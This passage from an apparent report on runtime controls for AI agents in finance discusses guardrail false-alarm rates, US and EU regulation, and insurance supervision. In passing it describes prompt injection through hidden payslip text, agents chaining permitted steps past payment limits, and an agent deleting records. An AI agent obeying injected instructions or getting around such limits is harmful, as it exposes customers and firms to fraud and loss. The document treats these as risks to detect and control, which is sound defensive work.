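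The guardrail's instructions list eight categories, including attempts to manipulate the system, violent crime, privacy, politics and hate. Fraud and money laundering come under non-violent crime. The list has no category for investment advice or promised returns, so it is close to a general one. This matters less for a payment assistant than it would for an investment adviser. Payments also go through fixed checks on the recipient's details, the balance and transaction limits, and screening for money laundering. The customer must then approve the payment, with a second form of authentication for larger amounts.

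Ryt AI had more than 50,000 users and handled about 80,000 transactions a month. According to Chua and colleagues, fewer than 1.5 per cent of logged cases contained a hallucination (a false or unsupported statement by the model), mostly in answers to general questions. The bank tolerates hallucinations in up to 2 per cent of those answers and 0.5 per cent of high-stakes tasks such as payments. At that volume, 0.5 per cent would be about 400 errors a month, so the customer's approval is an important safeguard.

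These figures do not show how well the guardrail works. Compliance experts gave the system a single risk score that covers both the guardrail and hallucinations, and the paper reports no separate detection or false alarm rate. It states that the guardrail raises fewer false alarms than fixed rules, but gives no measurement of this.

### Why most alarms can be false

A detector can be right about most messages and still produce mostly false alarms, because violations are rare. For example, a bank's assistant might handle 1,000,000 messages, of which 1,000 are violations. A detector that catches 95 per cent of the violations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other messages would raise 950 correct alerts and 9,990 false ones.

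| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Lawful messages | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 alarms are real, or about 9 per cent. In general, if p is the share of messages that are violations, r the share of violations caught and f the share of lawful messages flagged, then

share of alarms that are real = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

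When the violation rate p is small, lowering the false alarm rate f increases the share of alarms that are real far more than raising the detection rate r does. Catching 99 per cent of violations instead of 95 would leave that share at about 9 per cent, while cutting the false alarm rate from 1 to 0.1 per cent would raise it to 49 per cent. Gehrmann and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which one query in 10,000 is malicious and a detector with a 1 per cent false alarm rate blocks about 100 harmless queries for each malicious one.

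If the million messages arrive over a month and each alarm takes five minutes to review, the bank needs about 910 hours of review, or roughly six full-time staff. They would dismiss ten false alarms for every real one, and people who do that all day may start to dismiss the real ones too. If the bank has only two reviewers, the queue grows and customers wait.

Automatic blocking avoids the queue but refuses 9,990 lawful messages. Some customers may only have to rephrase a question, but an insurance claimant might not learn about a deadline. The refusals would probably fall most heavily on people whose honest questions resemble violations, and a poor detector would turn away a customer trying to report fraud. Dou and colleagues trained their detector on pairs of similar questions, one a violation and one honest, such as how to fabricate financial statements and how to identify fabricated ones.

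### Setting a threshold for each use

Many detectors produce a score, and the firm chooses the threshold above which a message is flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more violations and raises more false alarms. If the score is a true probability, a firm that wants to minimise its expected costs should flag a message when

probability of a violation > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed violation)

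If a missed violation costs 50 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2 per cent. The costs depend on the use. If the control misses a promise of returns in a message to a retail customer, the result could be a loss and a penalty, while the same sentence in an analyst's draft will still go through human review. The bank could therefore set a lower threshold for the customer assistant than for the drafting tool.

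However, scores are often not true probabilities. Li and colleagues found that models were often highly confident even when they were wrong about conversations with scattered advice. A firm has to check how often messages with a given score are actually violations before it relies on the formula.

The firm also decides what happens to a flagged message. It might block messages with very high scores, send the middle range to a reviewer and let the rest through. The right response depends on the use. Gehrmann and colleagues describe a tool that summarises companies. Its users may need to ask about lawsuits or child labour. They suggest the tool could answer these questions with a disclaimer but block attempts to obtain inside information. A disclaimer may not be enough for a firm with legal duties about advice.

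Published results cannot replace a test on the firm's own cases. The test set should include confirmed violations, ordinary messages and lawful messages that look suspicious, all labelled by people who know the rules. It needs enough cases to measure both missed violations and false alarms. *FinHarness* (2026), which tests a safety layer for finance agents, leaves a set of 856 attacks out of its main comparison because that set has no harmless cases. Even a few hundred ordinary cases may be too few. A detector that flags none of 649 ordinary questions could still have a false alarm rate of nearly 0.5 per cent, or almost 5,000 false alarms per million messages.

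Missed violations are even harder to measure once the system is running. In the example above, about one in 20,000 unflagged messages is a violation, so a reviewer who read 2,000 of them at random would probably find none. The bank also needs to test the detector periodically on known violations and count how many it catches.

The firm should repeat these tests whenever it changes the detector, its instructions or the model that writes the replies. ShieldGemma went from flagging none of Bloomberg's ordinary questions to flagging a third of them after a change in instructions alone. A new detector may also give the same messages higher or lower scores, so the old threshold may no longer suit it. Before switching, the firm can run the new version alongside the old one on live messages, without letting the new one block anything, and compare what the two versions flag.

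When a rule changes, labels in the test set may have to change, because a sentence that was lawful last year may now be a violation. Compliance staff have to relabel the affected cases and write new ones. Ryt Bank makes urgent updates by editing the guardrail's instructions, which Chua and colleagues say can block a newly reported attack within hours. The bank later retrains the guardrail to make the change last.

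Dou and colleagues tried a more automated method, training FinGuard on questions that it generated from ten unfamiliar policy documents. Its F1 score on 100 new violations rose from 68 to 94, which corresponds to catching 88 of them instead of 52. But the test included no lawful messages, so a detector that flagged every message would have scored 100. A firm using this method would still have to test the updated detector on lawful messages before letting it refuse customers.

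## What banking and securities rules require of a running AI system

Most banking and securities rules that apply to a running AI system require a result, such as restricted access to customer data, and let the firm choose the software to achieve it.

### US guidance on model risk

The Federal Reserve issued SR 11-7, the main US guidance on banks' statistical models, in 2011. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2. SR 26-2 is supervisory guidance, so it does not bind banks. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although a smaller bank that relies heavily on complex models may also need it.

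SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates, such as a program that estimates how likely a borrower is to default. The bank would normally validate such a program before using it. If an urgent need makes that impossible, the bank can limit how staff use the model or monitor it more closely. Once the model is running, the bank compares its estimates with what happened, and considers adjusting or rebuilding it if the errors pass a set threshold. Throughout, the bank has the model reviewed by experts who are independent enough to criticise it and senior enough to get changes made. The bank checks its most important models most rigorously.

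A footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI and agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Under the same footnote, a bank's own risk management and governance practices should determine the controls for any tool the guidance does not cover. The bank is therefore responsible for its agents but has no agreed method for checking them.

SR 26-2 can cover one part of an AI system and not another. When the loan agent requests a default estimate from a conventional scoring model, SR 26-2 covers the scoring model but not the agent that reads the payslips and recommends a decision. Runtime controls also differ in whether they are covered. A policy engine with fixed rules is not a model, because the definition excludes rule-based software that has no statistical theory behind it. A conventional classifier that gives each message a fraud score probably is a model. A language model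 that evaluates tool calls is generative AI, so it is out of scope. A bank that did only what SR 26-2 describes could have extensive validation records for its scoring model but none for the agent or the language model that evaluates its tool calls.

A bank can choose to use the same methods for an agent, and some of them work well. For example, it can compare the agent's recommendations with loan officers' decisions on the same files, or with later repayments. Validation before first use is less reassuring for an agent, because a supplier may update the underlying language model every few months.

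When the agencies issued SR 26-2, the OCC announced that they planned to publish a request for information, a formal invitation to comment, "in the near future". The request would cover banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. It is unclear whether the agencies have published it. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), which summarises the OCC's next major step in November, mentions feedback from stakeholders but no such request.

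### The OCC's framework for "Super Intelligence"

That next step was the OCC's guide for examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November. The title is misleading because the OCC uses the term, which it took from a recent executive order, for everything that US law previously called artificial intelligence, so an ordinary customer service chatbot counts. The OCC discloses that it prepared the guide with the help of AI and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

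The framework is a resource that examiners may use to decide what to look at. It is not binding and does not set supervisory expectations for banks. Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, because it can add to risks that banks already manage, such as credit losses and breaches of law. Banks do not have to set a separate limit on how much AI risk they will accept.

Banks have good reason to study the OCC's AI guidance for examiners. Such guidance lacks the force of a rule, but banks typically follow it closely (Schroeder, 2026, *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*). The OCC's document also addresses much of what SR 26-2 leaves out, since the agency describes it as more applicable to generative and agentic systems than to conventional models.

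The OCC groups the framework's sixteen components into six pillars. The table lists each pillar with an example for the agent that handled the bakery's payment. The examples do not come from the OCC.

| Pillar | What examiners consider | Example for the payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the bank permits | The agent may pay approved payees but may not approve new ones |
| Risk | What happens if an output or action is wrong | The bank may be unable to recover a payment to a fraudster |
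| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | The policy engine refuses payments above $1,000 |
| Oversight | Who monitors the agent and who is accountable for it | A named manager is responsible, and a team responds to alerts |
| Resilience | How the bank contains a failure and keeps working | Staff can stop the agent and make urgent payments themselves |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work | The log shows that the engine refused a dummy payment above the limit |

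#### Risk tiers

The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting AI systems into risk tiers, with controls that could become stricter as the potential consequences of failure or misuse increase. A bank may classify a system by those consequences, by how much authority the system has to act and by how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication matters less than these factors. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

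*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists further factors, including whether the bank can reverse an action, how sensitive the data are and how broad the system's permissions are. Because permissions count, a runtime control could affect the classification as well as the risk. An agent that can pay any amount to anyone is more dangerous than one with a $1,000 limit and a list of approved payees, even if both use the same model. The bank would have to show that the agent cannot get around the limit.

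#### Human control

The framework distinguishes a human in the loop, who reviews and approves an output or action before it takes effect, from a human on the loop, who actively monitors the system and can intervene. The bank might require an employee to approve the first payment to a new payee, and have a team monitor routine payments as they go out.

According to Morrison Foerster, the person monitoring an AI agent needs both the authority and the practical ability to intervene. This is difficult when the agent acts quickly. An employee who has to ask another department to stop the agent lacks the authority, and one who receives an alert ten minutes after the money has left is too late to stop the payment. The choice between monitoring an agent and approving its actions in advance can depend on volume as well as consequences. A reviewer who has to approve a thousand payments a day may start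 approving them without checking.

#### Cybersecurity and monitoring

For cybersecurity, the framework suggests treating an agent's permissions and tools as part of its attack surface, the set of points an attacker could exploit. An attacker who takes control of an agent through prompt injection can use every permission the agent has, including those it has never needed. This supports the auditors in Guda and colleagues' study, who objected to accounts with broad permissions even though nobody had found an agent misusing them. The framework also suggests controls for identity, data and model integrity, incident response and recovery.

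Monitoring may need to cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. A payment agent that handles 99.99 per cent of requests correctly would perform very well on average but could still wrongly transfer a customer's life savings. The framework also refers to real-time observability, meaning that staff can see what the agent is doing as it works.

The resilience section covers both the bank's own agents and outside agents that reach the bank through its channels. A bank that blocks customers' agents from moving money, as JPMorgan does, would therefore still need a plan for an agent that gets in or overloads its systems.

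#### Auditability

The framework treats documentation and auditability as part of assurance, alongside testing, vendor risk and internal audit, to provide evidence that controls remain effective. It also suggests that, before deployment and after any material change, a bank may document an agent's purpose, who or what can start it, which data and systems it can access, what it can do and when a person must review or suspend it.

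That document gives an auditor an agreed limit against which to judge the agent's log.

Most of the framework's suggestions use "may" or "could", so an examiner cannot cite a bank for failing to follow them. Following them also does not prove that the bank has done enough.

### The states' examination guide and autumn scrutiny

State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of US banks by number, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). But several of the largest banks, including JPMorgan Chase, operate mainly under national charters and answer to the OCC. In mid-September 2026, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the states' umbrella group, published a guide to examining AI, with questions examiners may ask, documents they may request and risk tiers they may use.

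The guide supports examinations and creates no new law. *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (PYMNTS, 2026) points out that it is broader than SR 26-2 because it includes generative AI. It also matters to smaller banks, which are mostly below the $30 billion at which the federal agencies expect their guidance to be most relevant. A small bank that buys a lending agent from a software company may never have written down what the agent can access. A list of likely document requests gives the bank a reason to do so before an examination, and to get from the vendor any documents it cannot produce itself.

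By mid-November, state regulators were making AI part of their routine supervision of banks and of lenders and other financial firms without a bank charter. PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026) reports that firms now face more concrete expectations for documenting how they use AI, manage its risks and protect consumers. Together with the OCC's framework, this was a considerable change from June, when federal examiners were mainly trying to find out what banks were doing. The new documents give examiners a common set of questions but do not show how strictly examiners will judge the answers.

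Investment firms also face more questions from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US securities markets and examines investment advisers and brokers. In August, *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks* (Shaw, 2026) reported that firms were using AI more than ever but few had clear policies on human oversight or vendors' cybersecurity.

### Rules for brokers

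The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that oversees US brokers under the SEC's supervision. Its 2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report, published in December 2025, has a section on generative AI that discusses agents. The report describes risks and practices but creates no new requirements.

FINRA warns that an AI agent may act without human approval, exceed the authority its user intended or mishandle sensitive data. Its many steps can also make an outcome hard to trace or explain, and a general-purpose agent may lack the securities knowledge to do a task properly. FINRA suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems and data, where to require human involvement, how to track the agent's actions and decisions, and how to set guardrails on its behavior. For generative AI more broadly, FINRA mentions logging prompts and outputs and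 recording which model version was used and when.

FINRA's Rule 3110, an older binding rule that does not mention AI, requires each broker to maintain a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities laws and FINRA's own rules. If a broker's assistant tells retired customers to put all their savings into one risky bond, the broker cannot avoid responsibility by pointing out that software wrote the message. The rule does not specify whether the broker must screen each message before sending it or may have staff review a sample afterwards. A broker that reviews only a sample would need to explain why that is reasonable for an assistant that can send thousands of messages an hour.

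The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange or similar trading system. These brokers must have controls that block orders exceeding preset credit or capital limits before they reach the market. The controls must also reject orders that appear erroneous because of their price or size, or because they duplicate others. With limited exceptions, the broker must have direct and exclusive control over these controls.

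This effectively makes a runtime control a legal requirement, whether an order comes from a person, a conventional trading program or an agent. A model that only warns the trading desk about an oversized order would not be enough, because the order would still go through. The European Union has comparable rules for algorithmic trading, which require investment firms to check orders before sending them and to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders immediately in an emergency.

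These rules cover only a narrow part of an agent's work. They would stop an agent from ordering a million shares instead of a thousand, but they would not catch one that gives a customer misleading advice or reads a confidential file.

### The Safeguards Rule

The Safeguards Rule is a US regulation on the security of customer information. The Federal Trade Commission enforces it against nonbank financial firms, including mortgage lenders, finance companies, debt collectors and tax preparers. Banks must meet similar standards set by their supervisors, and brokers must follow the SEC's Regulation S-P.

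Several of the rule's requirements affect an AI agent that handles customer information, although the rule does not mention AI. A firm must let each authorised user access only the information they need. It must encrypt customer information in storage and when sending it over external networks, or use an equivalent protection approved by its responsible security officer. It must also log what authorised users do and be able to detect when they access, use or tamper with customer information without permission.

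A mortgage lender that uses an agent to check applicants' documents could give the agent a credential that works only for the current application, record each file request at a gateway, and send an alert if the agent requests an unrelated file. The rule does not require this design, but a shared account with access to every customer's file would be hard to justify, and a log that recorded only that account's name would make misuse difficult to trace.

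The rule defines an authorised user as an employee, contractor, agent, customer or other person with permission to access the firm's systems or data. "Agent" here means a person or company acting for the firm, so it is debatable whether an AI agent is an authorised user. A lender should not rely on the argument that it isn't, because customer information remains protected whichever software reads it, and a person or company is responsible for each AI agent's access.

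The firm must also regularly test or monitor its main safeguards. If it does not monitor its systems continuously, it must run a penetration test (a simulated attack) every year and look for known vulnerabilities at least every six months. Firms with information on fewer than 5,000 consumers are exempt from some of the rule, including this testing schedule. Neither test necessarily includes prompt injection. A tester could confirm that outsiders cannot break into the lender's servers without giving the agent a payslip with hidden instructions, so the lender has to ask for that test explicitly.

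### The EU's AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding law, but its most demanding operational duties apply only to AI systems it classifies as high-risk. In banking, these are mainly systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness or set their credit scores, with an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. The loan agent would therefore almost certainly be high-risk if it assessed applicants in the EU. The agent that pays the bakery's repair bill and most customer service assistants would not be.

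A firm's duties depend on its role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A bank that buys a finished loan agent is normally only a deployer. A bank that builds one around another company's language model is likely to be both provider and deployer, with the duties of each. A buyer can also become a provider by substantially modifying a high-risk system.

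| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires in operation | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, logs | Provider | The system can automatically record events that help to identify risks and monitor its operation | The format of the logs and, for credit systems, the exact events |
| 14, oversight | Provider | People can understand, monitor, override and stop the system | Whether a person approves each decision |
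| 15, security | Provider | The system is suitably accurate, copes with errors and resists attacks | Which technical defences to use |
| 26, use | Deployer | The firm follows the instructions, assigns competent people to oversee the system, monitors it and keeps its logs | How to organise the monitoring |

Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limitations and remain aware that they may trust its output too readily. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to halt the system safely with a stop button or similar procedure. For the loan agent, a loan officer should be able to reject a recommendation and decide the application independently, which a screen with only an "accept" button would not allow. The Act does not require the officer to approve every recommendation, but other laws may limit decisions made without human involvement.

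Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the deployer to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. Financial firms can meet the general duty to monitor by following the governance rules in existing EU financial law, and they keep the AI logs with the records required by those laws. However, a bank whose existing procedures never examine an agent's behaviour would still have a gap in its monitoring.

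The EU has deferred these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the category that includes credit assessment, largely because the technical standards that would help firms comply were not ready. Systems already in use by the new date come under most of these duties only if their design later changes significantly. A bank could therefore keep running an older loan agent without meeting them, but frequent updates to the agent could add up to a significant change and trigger the duties.

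#### Does the Act prescribe runtime guardrails?

None of the four AI Act articles mentions guardrails, gateways or policy engines, or requires software that screens every input and output. The text therefore does not support vendors' common claim that the Act prescribes runtime guardrails.

Article 15 comes closest, requiring high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised people to change their use, output or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, including inputs designed to make a model err. Hidden text on a payslip fits that description. The provider could use a guardrail to detect the text, but it could also restrict the agent's tools to limit the damage from a successful injection, or have the system verify income with the employer. The words "where appropriate" leave room for all these approaches.

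A guardrail also would not satisfy the other articles. Even if a vendor's product blocked every attack, the loan agent would fail Article 12 if it kept no usable logs, and Article 14 if loan officers could not override it. A vendor could accurately claim that a guardrail can help a provider of a high-risk system meet part of Article 15, and that its records may help with Article 12. That claim would be irrelevant to the bakery's payment agent, which is not high-risk.

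Among these sources, the one that does mention guardrails for agents is FINRA's report, which is not binding and does not apply in Europe.

### The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since 17 January 2025 to most types of EU financial firm, including banks, payment companies, investment firms and insurers, with lighter requirements for some of the smallest. It covers a firm's information technology in general, so it applies to an agent running on the firm's systems whether or not the AI Act classifies the agent as high-risk. The delay to the AI Act does not affect DORA.

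Article 10 of DORA requires firms to detect unusual activity promptly, including cyberattacks and network performance problems. The detection system must have several layers of control, set thresholds that trigger incident response, and automatically alert the staff responsible. Firms must regularly test the system and have enough resources to monitor what users do.

For the payment agent, a bank could set separate alerts for an unusual number of payments, repeated refusals by the policy engine and connections to unfamiliar network addresses. If an attacker avoided the first by sending a few large payments, the refusals might still trigger the second. DORA does not prescribe thresholds for these alerts, and it would not be enough to write the alerts to a log that nobody reads. When an alert reveals a serious incident, separate reporting deadlines apply.

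DORA also requires a testing programme. At least once a year, all but the smallest firms must test every system that supports critical or important functions, using testers who are independent of the work they assess. Tests can include vulnerability scans, source code reviews, simulated scenarios and penetration tests. Authorities also require certain firms to undergo a more demanding test, normally at least every three years, in which testers imitate real attackers and target live systems.

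An agent that makes payments would probably support a critical or important function, so it would belong in the annual testing programme. A useful test would send it false invoices and hidden instructions, take its policy engine offline and check whether staff can stop it. As with the Safeguards Rule, the firm has to add these AI-specific attacks itself, because DORA's list of tests is general.

DORA is about keeping systems secure and available. If the loan agent refuses an applicant for an unlawful reason while its software works normally, other laws determine whether the bank is at fault.

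### The dispute over flexible guidance

US supervisors have chosen flexible guidance over detailed rules for generative AI and agents, and people in banking and government disagree about whether this is wise.

The main argument for flexibility is that detailed rules would soon be out of date. The agencies said they left agents out of SR 26-2 because the technology is changing quickly, and the OCC plans to update its framework regularly for the same reason. A 2023 rule requiring banks to filter chatbot output, for example, would have done little about agents that send payments. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) notes that regulators have signalled that rapid progress makes definitive guidance impractical, but argues that banks still have to confront the risks. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, adds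 in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have some tools to ensure that AI systems operate safely.

An American Banker opinion article, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, complains that SR 26-2 leaves bankers to resolve many concerns about AI, and especially agents, by themselves. It cites a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978 per cent between 2021 and 2025. That figure is weak evidence about banks, because very few people used generative AI in 2021 and the lawsuits concern every industry. But the complaint about uncertainty does not depend on it. A bank might spend heavily on checking every tool call and later learn that its examiner cared more about vendor contracts, while a more cautious bank might avoid a useful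 and safe system.

In September, state attorneys general warned Congress that AI threatens the financial system. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that they want Congress to take a firmer approach than the federal agencies that excluded AI agents from their guidance.

The argument that rules become outdated is persuasive against rules that specify a technology, but much less so against rules that specify a result. The market access rule long predates brokers' use of language models, and it still works because it identifies the orders a broker must stop without prescribing the software. Supervisors could similarly require banks to be able to halt any agent that moves money, or to trace each payment to the customer who requested it. Those requirements would probably remain sensible as the models changed.

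However, rules about results still leave some guesswork. The AI Act mostly specifies results, yet the EU had to delay the Act's high-risk duties while firms waited for technical standards. Regulators can easily state that an order must not exceed a limit, but it is much harder to state how accurate a loan agent's reading of a payslip must be, or how often a person should check it. For those questions, guidance that supervisors can revise as evidence accumulates seems more suitable than a fixed rule.

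Flexible guidance also depends on examiners being able to object when a bank misuses it. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged federal regulators to abandon recent policies that make it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism of banks. The senator warned that those policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI risks. If examiners have to wait for a loss or a clear breach of law before formally objecting, a bank that cannot stop its payment agent quickly may not fix the problem in time.

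## What insurance rules require of a running AI system

Insurers use AI at several stages of a policy. In underwriting, where the insurer decides whether to cover someone and on what terms, a system can extract facts from an application or recommend a refusal. In pricing, a model estimates how much an applicant's claims are likely to cost. After a loss, AI can sort claims, compare them with the policy and propose a payment, or refer suspicious ones to fraud investigators. Insurance law mostly governs the decision the customer receives, so the insurer has the same duties whether an employee or an AI agent made it.

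### AIG and Allianz

American International Group (AIG), a US insurer, built an underwriting system with the AI company Anthropic and the software company Palantir. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) cites AIG's own figures from an early rollout, in which the company reviewed business more than five times as fast and the accuracy of its data rose from 75 per cent to over 90 per cent. An early rollout may not predict results across a whole insurer. Accuracy just above 90 per cent would also leave almost one item in ten wrong. If the system misreads a building's value, a runtime control that checks that value against a limit may give the wrong result.

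In July 2025 the Australian business of the German insurer Allianz introduced Project Nemo, in which seven agents handle claims of up to A$500 for food that spoiled during a power cut. Allianz reports that this cut processing and settlement time by 80 per cent, and that an employee still makes the final decision on each payout. These are simple claims with little money at stake, so the time saving would probably be smaller for a disputed injury claim.

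### State supervision and the model bulletin

States are the main insurance regulators in the United States. Each state's insurance department licenses insurers, oversees their prices and examines how they treat customers. The heads of these departments coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which drafts model laws and bulletins and publishes handbooks for examiners. Each state decides whether to adopt them.

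In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI, which a state can issue under its own name. By early 2026, 23 states and Washington, D.C. had adopted it, according to *NAIC AI Systems Tool Enters 12-State Pilot in 2026* (Mills, 2026). New York and Colorado have their own rules.

The bulletin is supervisory guidance, but it states that binding laws on unfair trade practices and claims apply to decisions that AI makes or supports. It calls for each insurer to have a written programme for using AI responsibly, with stricter controls where AI could harm consumers more. The programme should cover governance, internal controls, testing for errors and unfair discrimination, and the use of other companies' systems and data. An insurer could cite a policy engine as one of its internal controls, but the bulletin does not require one.

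Insurers' trade groups want the rules to remain guidance. According to NAIC minutes (2025), a representative of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association said the industry saw no need for a model law on AI. Such a law would bind insurers in every state that enacted it.

The NAIC has also proposed a registry of companies that supply insurers with AI models and data. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the registry would not relieve insurers of their duty to check their vendors.

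### Payment limits, deadlines and denials

State laws on claims handling commonly forbid insurers from misrepresenting a policy, refusing a claim without a reasonable investigation, or failing to answer a customer promptly. Runtime controls can enforce some of these rules much better than others.

Suppose a home insurer lets its AI agent settle water damage claims up to $2,500. If the agent estimates the damage from a burst pipe at $4,000, the policy engine sends the claim to an adjuster, an employee who assesses losses. Kurady and colleagues show that a series of permitted steps can still take a case past a limit.

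The payment limit does less to protect the customer. If the agent underestimates the same damage at $2,400, the claim falls within its authority and the insurer underpays without anyone reviewing the claim. To find such errors, the insurer needs a second estimate for some smaller claims, for instance from an adjuster who has not seen the agent's figure.

Deadlines are also easy to check. In California, an insurer generally has 15 days to acknowledge a claim and 40 days to accept or deny it after receiving proof of the loss. A control can start a timer when the claim arrives and alert a manager on day 30. It can confirm that the agent requested a plumber's report, but not that the investigation was reasonable, because that depends on what the report contained and what else a careful adjuster would have asked.

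Some decisions legally require a qualified person. Under a California law in force since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or modify care on the ground that it is not medically necessary. A health insurer can set a gateway to hold every such denial until the claims system contains a decision from someone with the right licence. If all letters leave through the gateway, the agent cannot send a denial by itself.

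The gateway cannot detect whether the physician considered the case or just clicked a button. Kurady and colleagues cite studies in which reviewers relied too heavily on automated recommendations. Logs can provide some evidence, such as how long the physician had the file open and how often they disagreed with the agent. A physician who accepts 300 recommended denials in a morning almost certainly has not read the files. Slower work is harder to interpret, because a file can stay open while nobody reads it.

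### The NAIC's questions for examiners

The NAIC has been developing a set of questions to help state examiners find out how insurers use AI. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026), the NAIC renamed it from the "AI Systems Evaluation Tool" to the "AI Risk Evaluation Supplement" to reduce confusion about its purpose, since it is not a certification, a rating or a new law.

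Draft 5.0, which the NAIC (2026) prepared for a 31 August meeting, contains four questionnaires. Examiners may use any of them and change the questions. The table's last two columns are not part of the draft.

| Questionnaire | What it asks about | What runtime controls can contribute | What they cannot settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The number of AI systems in each part of the business, and the models that affect customers or finances | Gateway logs can reveal systems missing from the insurer's list | Whether other systems bypass the gateway |
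| B | The insurer's AI programme, including human review and how staff find and correct errors | Logs show which actions the controls blocked and which decisions staff changed | Whether the board understands the risks |
| C | High-risk models, including their limitations, testing and monitoring | Records show which model version handled each case | Whether the model discriminates unfairly |
| D | The data behind the models, from aerial images to driving behaviour and voice analysis | A check can keep a forbidden type of data out of the model | Whether permitted data stand in for forbidden data |

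The draft's definition of "direct consumer impact" includes systems that only advise a person, if their output could affect a customer's price, eligibility or claim. An insurer therefore cannot exclude an agent just because an employee makes the final decision. The draft defines an "adverse consumer outcome" as a decision that harms a customer by violating insurance standards, so a correct denial would not count.

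Examiners want insurers to rate each model's inherent risk, its risk before any controls. A strict payment limit might therefore leave a claims agent's rating unchanged, and the insurer would describe the limit elsewhere as evidence of how it manages the risk. Under the OCC's framework, by contrast, narrow permissions could put a bank's agent in a lower tier.

The questions also cover a much wider range of technology than the federal guidance on banks' models, which excludes generative AI and agents. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reports that the NAIC was broadening its pilot. Draft 5.0 has separate columns for generative AI and agents, other machine learning, and generalised linear models. Generalised linear models are a long-established statistical method that insurers use, for example, to relate a driver's age to the chance of an accident.

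Twelve states, including California, Colorado, Florida and Pennsylvania, began testing the questions in March 2026. Some used them in examinations they had already planned, and others sent them as a separate questionnaire. The pilot was due to run until the end of September, although the NAIC warned that some states might take longer. After two rounds of public comment, regulators planned to consider a final version at the NAIC's *2026 Fall National Meeting* (2026), from 14 to 17 November. It is unclear whether they adopted it.

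California has sent insurers a survey on their use of AI, with answers due by 30 December, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026). A public workshop on 15 December will cover subjects such as human oversight, fairness and insurers' responsibility for vendors' technology. The results will help the state decide whether it needs further safeguards.

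### What regulators heard about agents

At an NAIC meeting in August 2026, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a firm that rates insurers' financial strength, told regulators that most insurers' AI agents were still in early pilots. Many did low-stakes work, such as answering common questions. He said that when he asked insurers how they governed AI, their most consistent answer was that a human was in the loop, but he had seen little documentation.

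Imsirovic suggested that an agent's need for approval should depend on the action, since looking up an insurance policy is very different from changing it or issuing a payment. A policy engine suits this because each action uses a different tool call. He said regulators should check that an agent has tested permissions, logs that let the insurer reconstruct what happened, and a way to stop it and return the process to a safe state. Prior approval matters more for payments because stopping the agent does not recover money already sent.

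Gennady Stolyarov, a Nevada regulator, distinguished errors that an insurer can correct from those it cannot. If a chatbot gives a customer false information, an employee can contact the customer and correct the mistake. If an agent permanently deletes the insurer's claims records to free up storage, the company might not recover. Runtime controls are much more reliable at preventing such deletions than at catching false statements, because the insurer can deny the agent any tool that deletes records.

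Imsirovic also warned that approving a model may not be the same as approving its deployment. He cited tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which the same models performed 59 per cent better at multi-step cyberattacks when testers let them process ten times as much text. An insurer could similarly make an agent more capable, and more dangerous, by giving it more time or better tools.

Questionnaire C in Draft 5.0 has a line for each model's version number but none for an agent's tools or permissions. An insurer that records only the version could truthfully report no change after giving its claims agent access to the payment system. A better record would include the agent's tools, permissions and limits on each date.

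### New York and Colorado

New York's Department of Financial Services supervises both banks and insurers. Its Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, issued in July 2024, is guidance on using AI and outside consumer data in underwriting and pricing. Before using them, an insurer should carry out a three-step assessment:

1. Determine whether the system has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group, such as people of one race, or on customers in similar circumstances.
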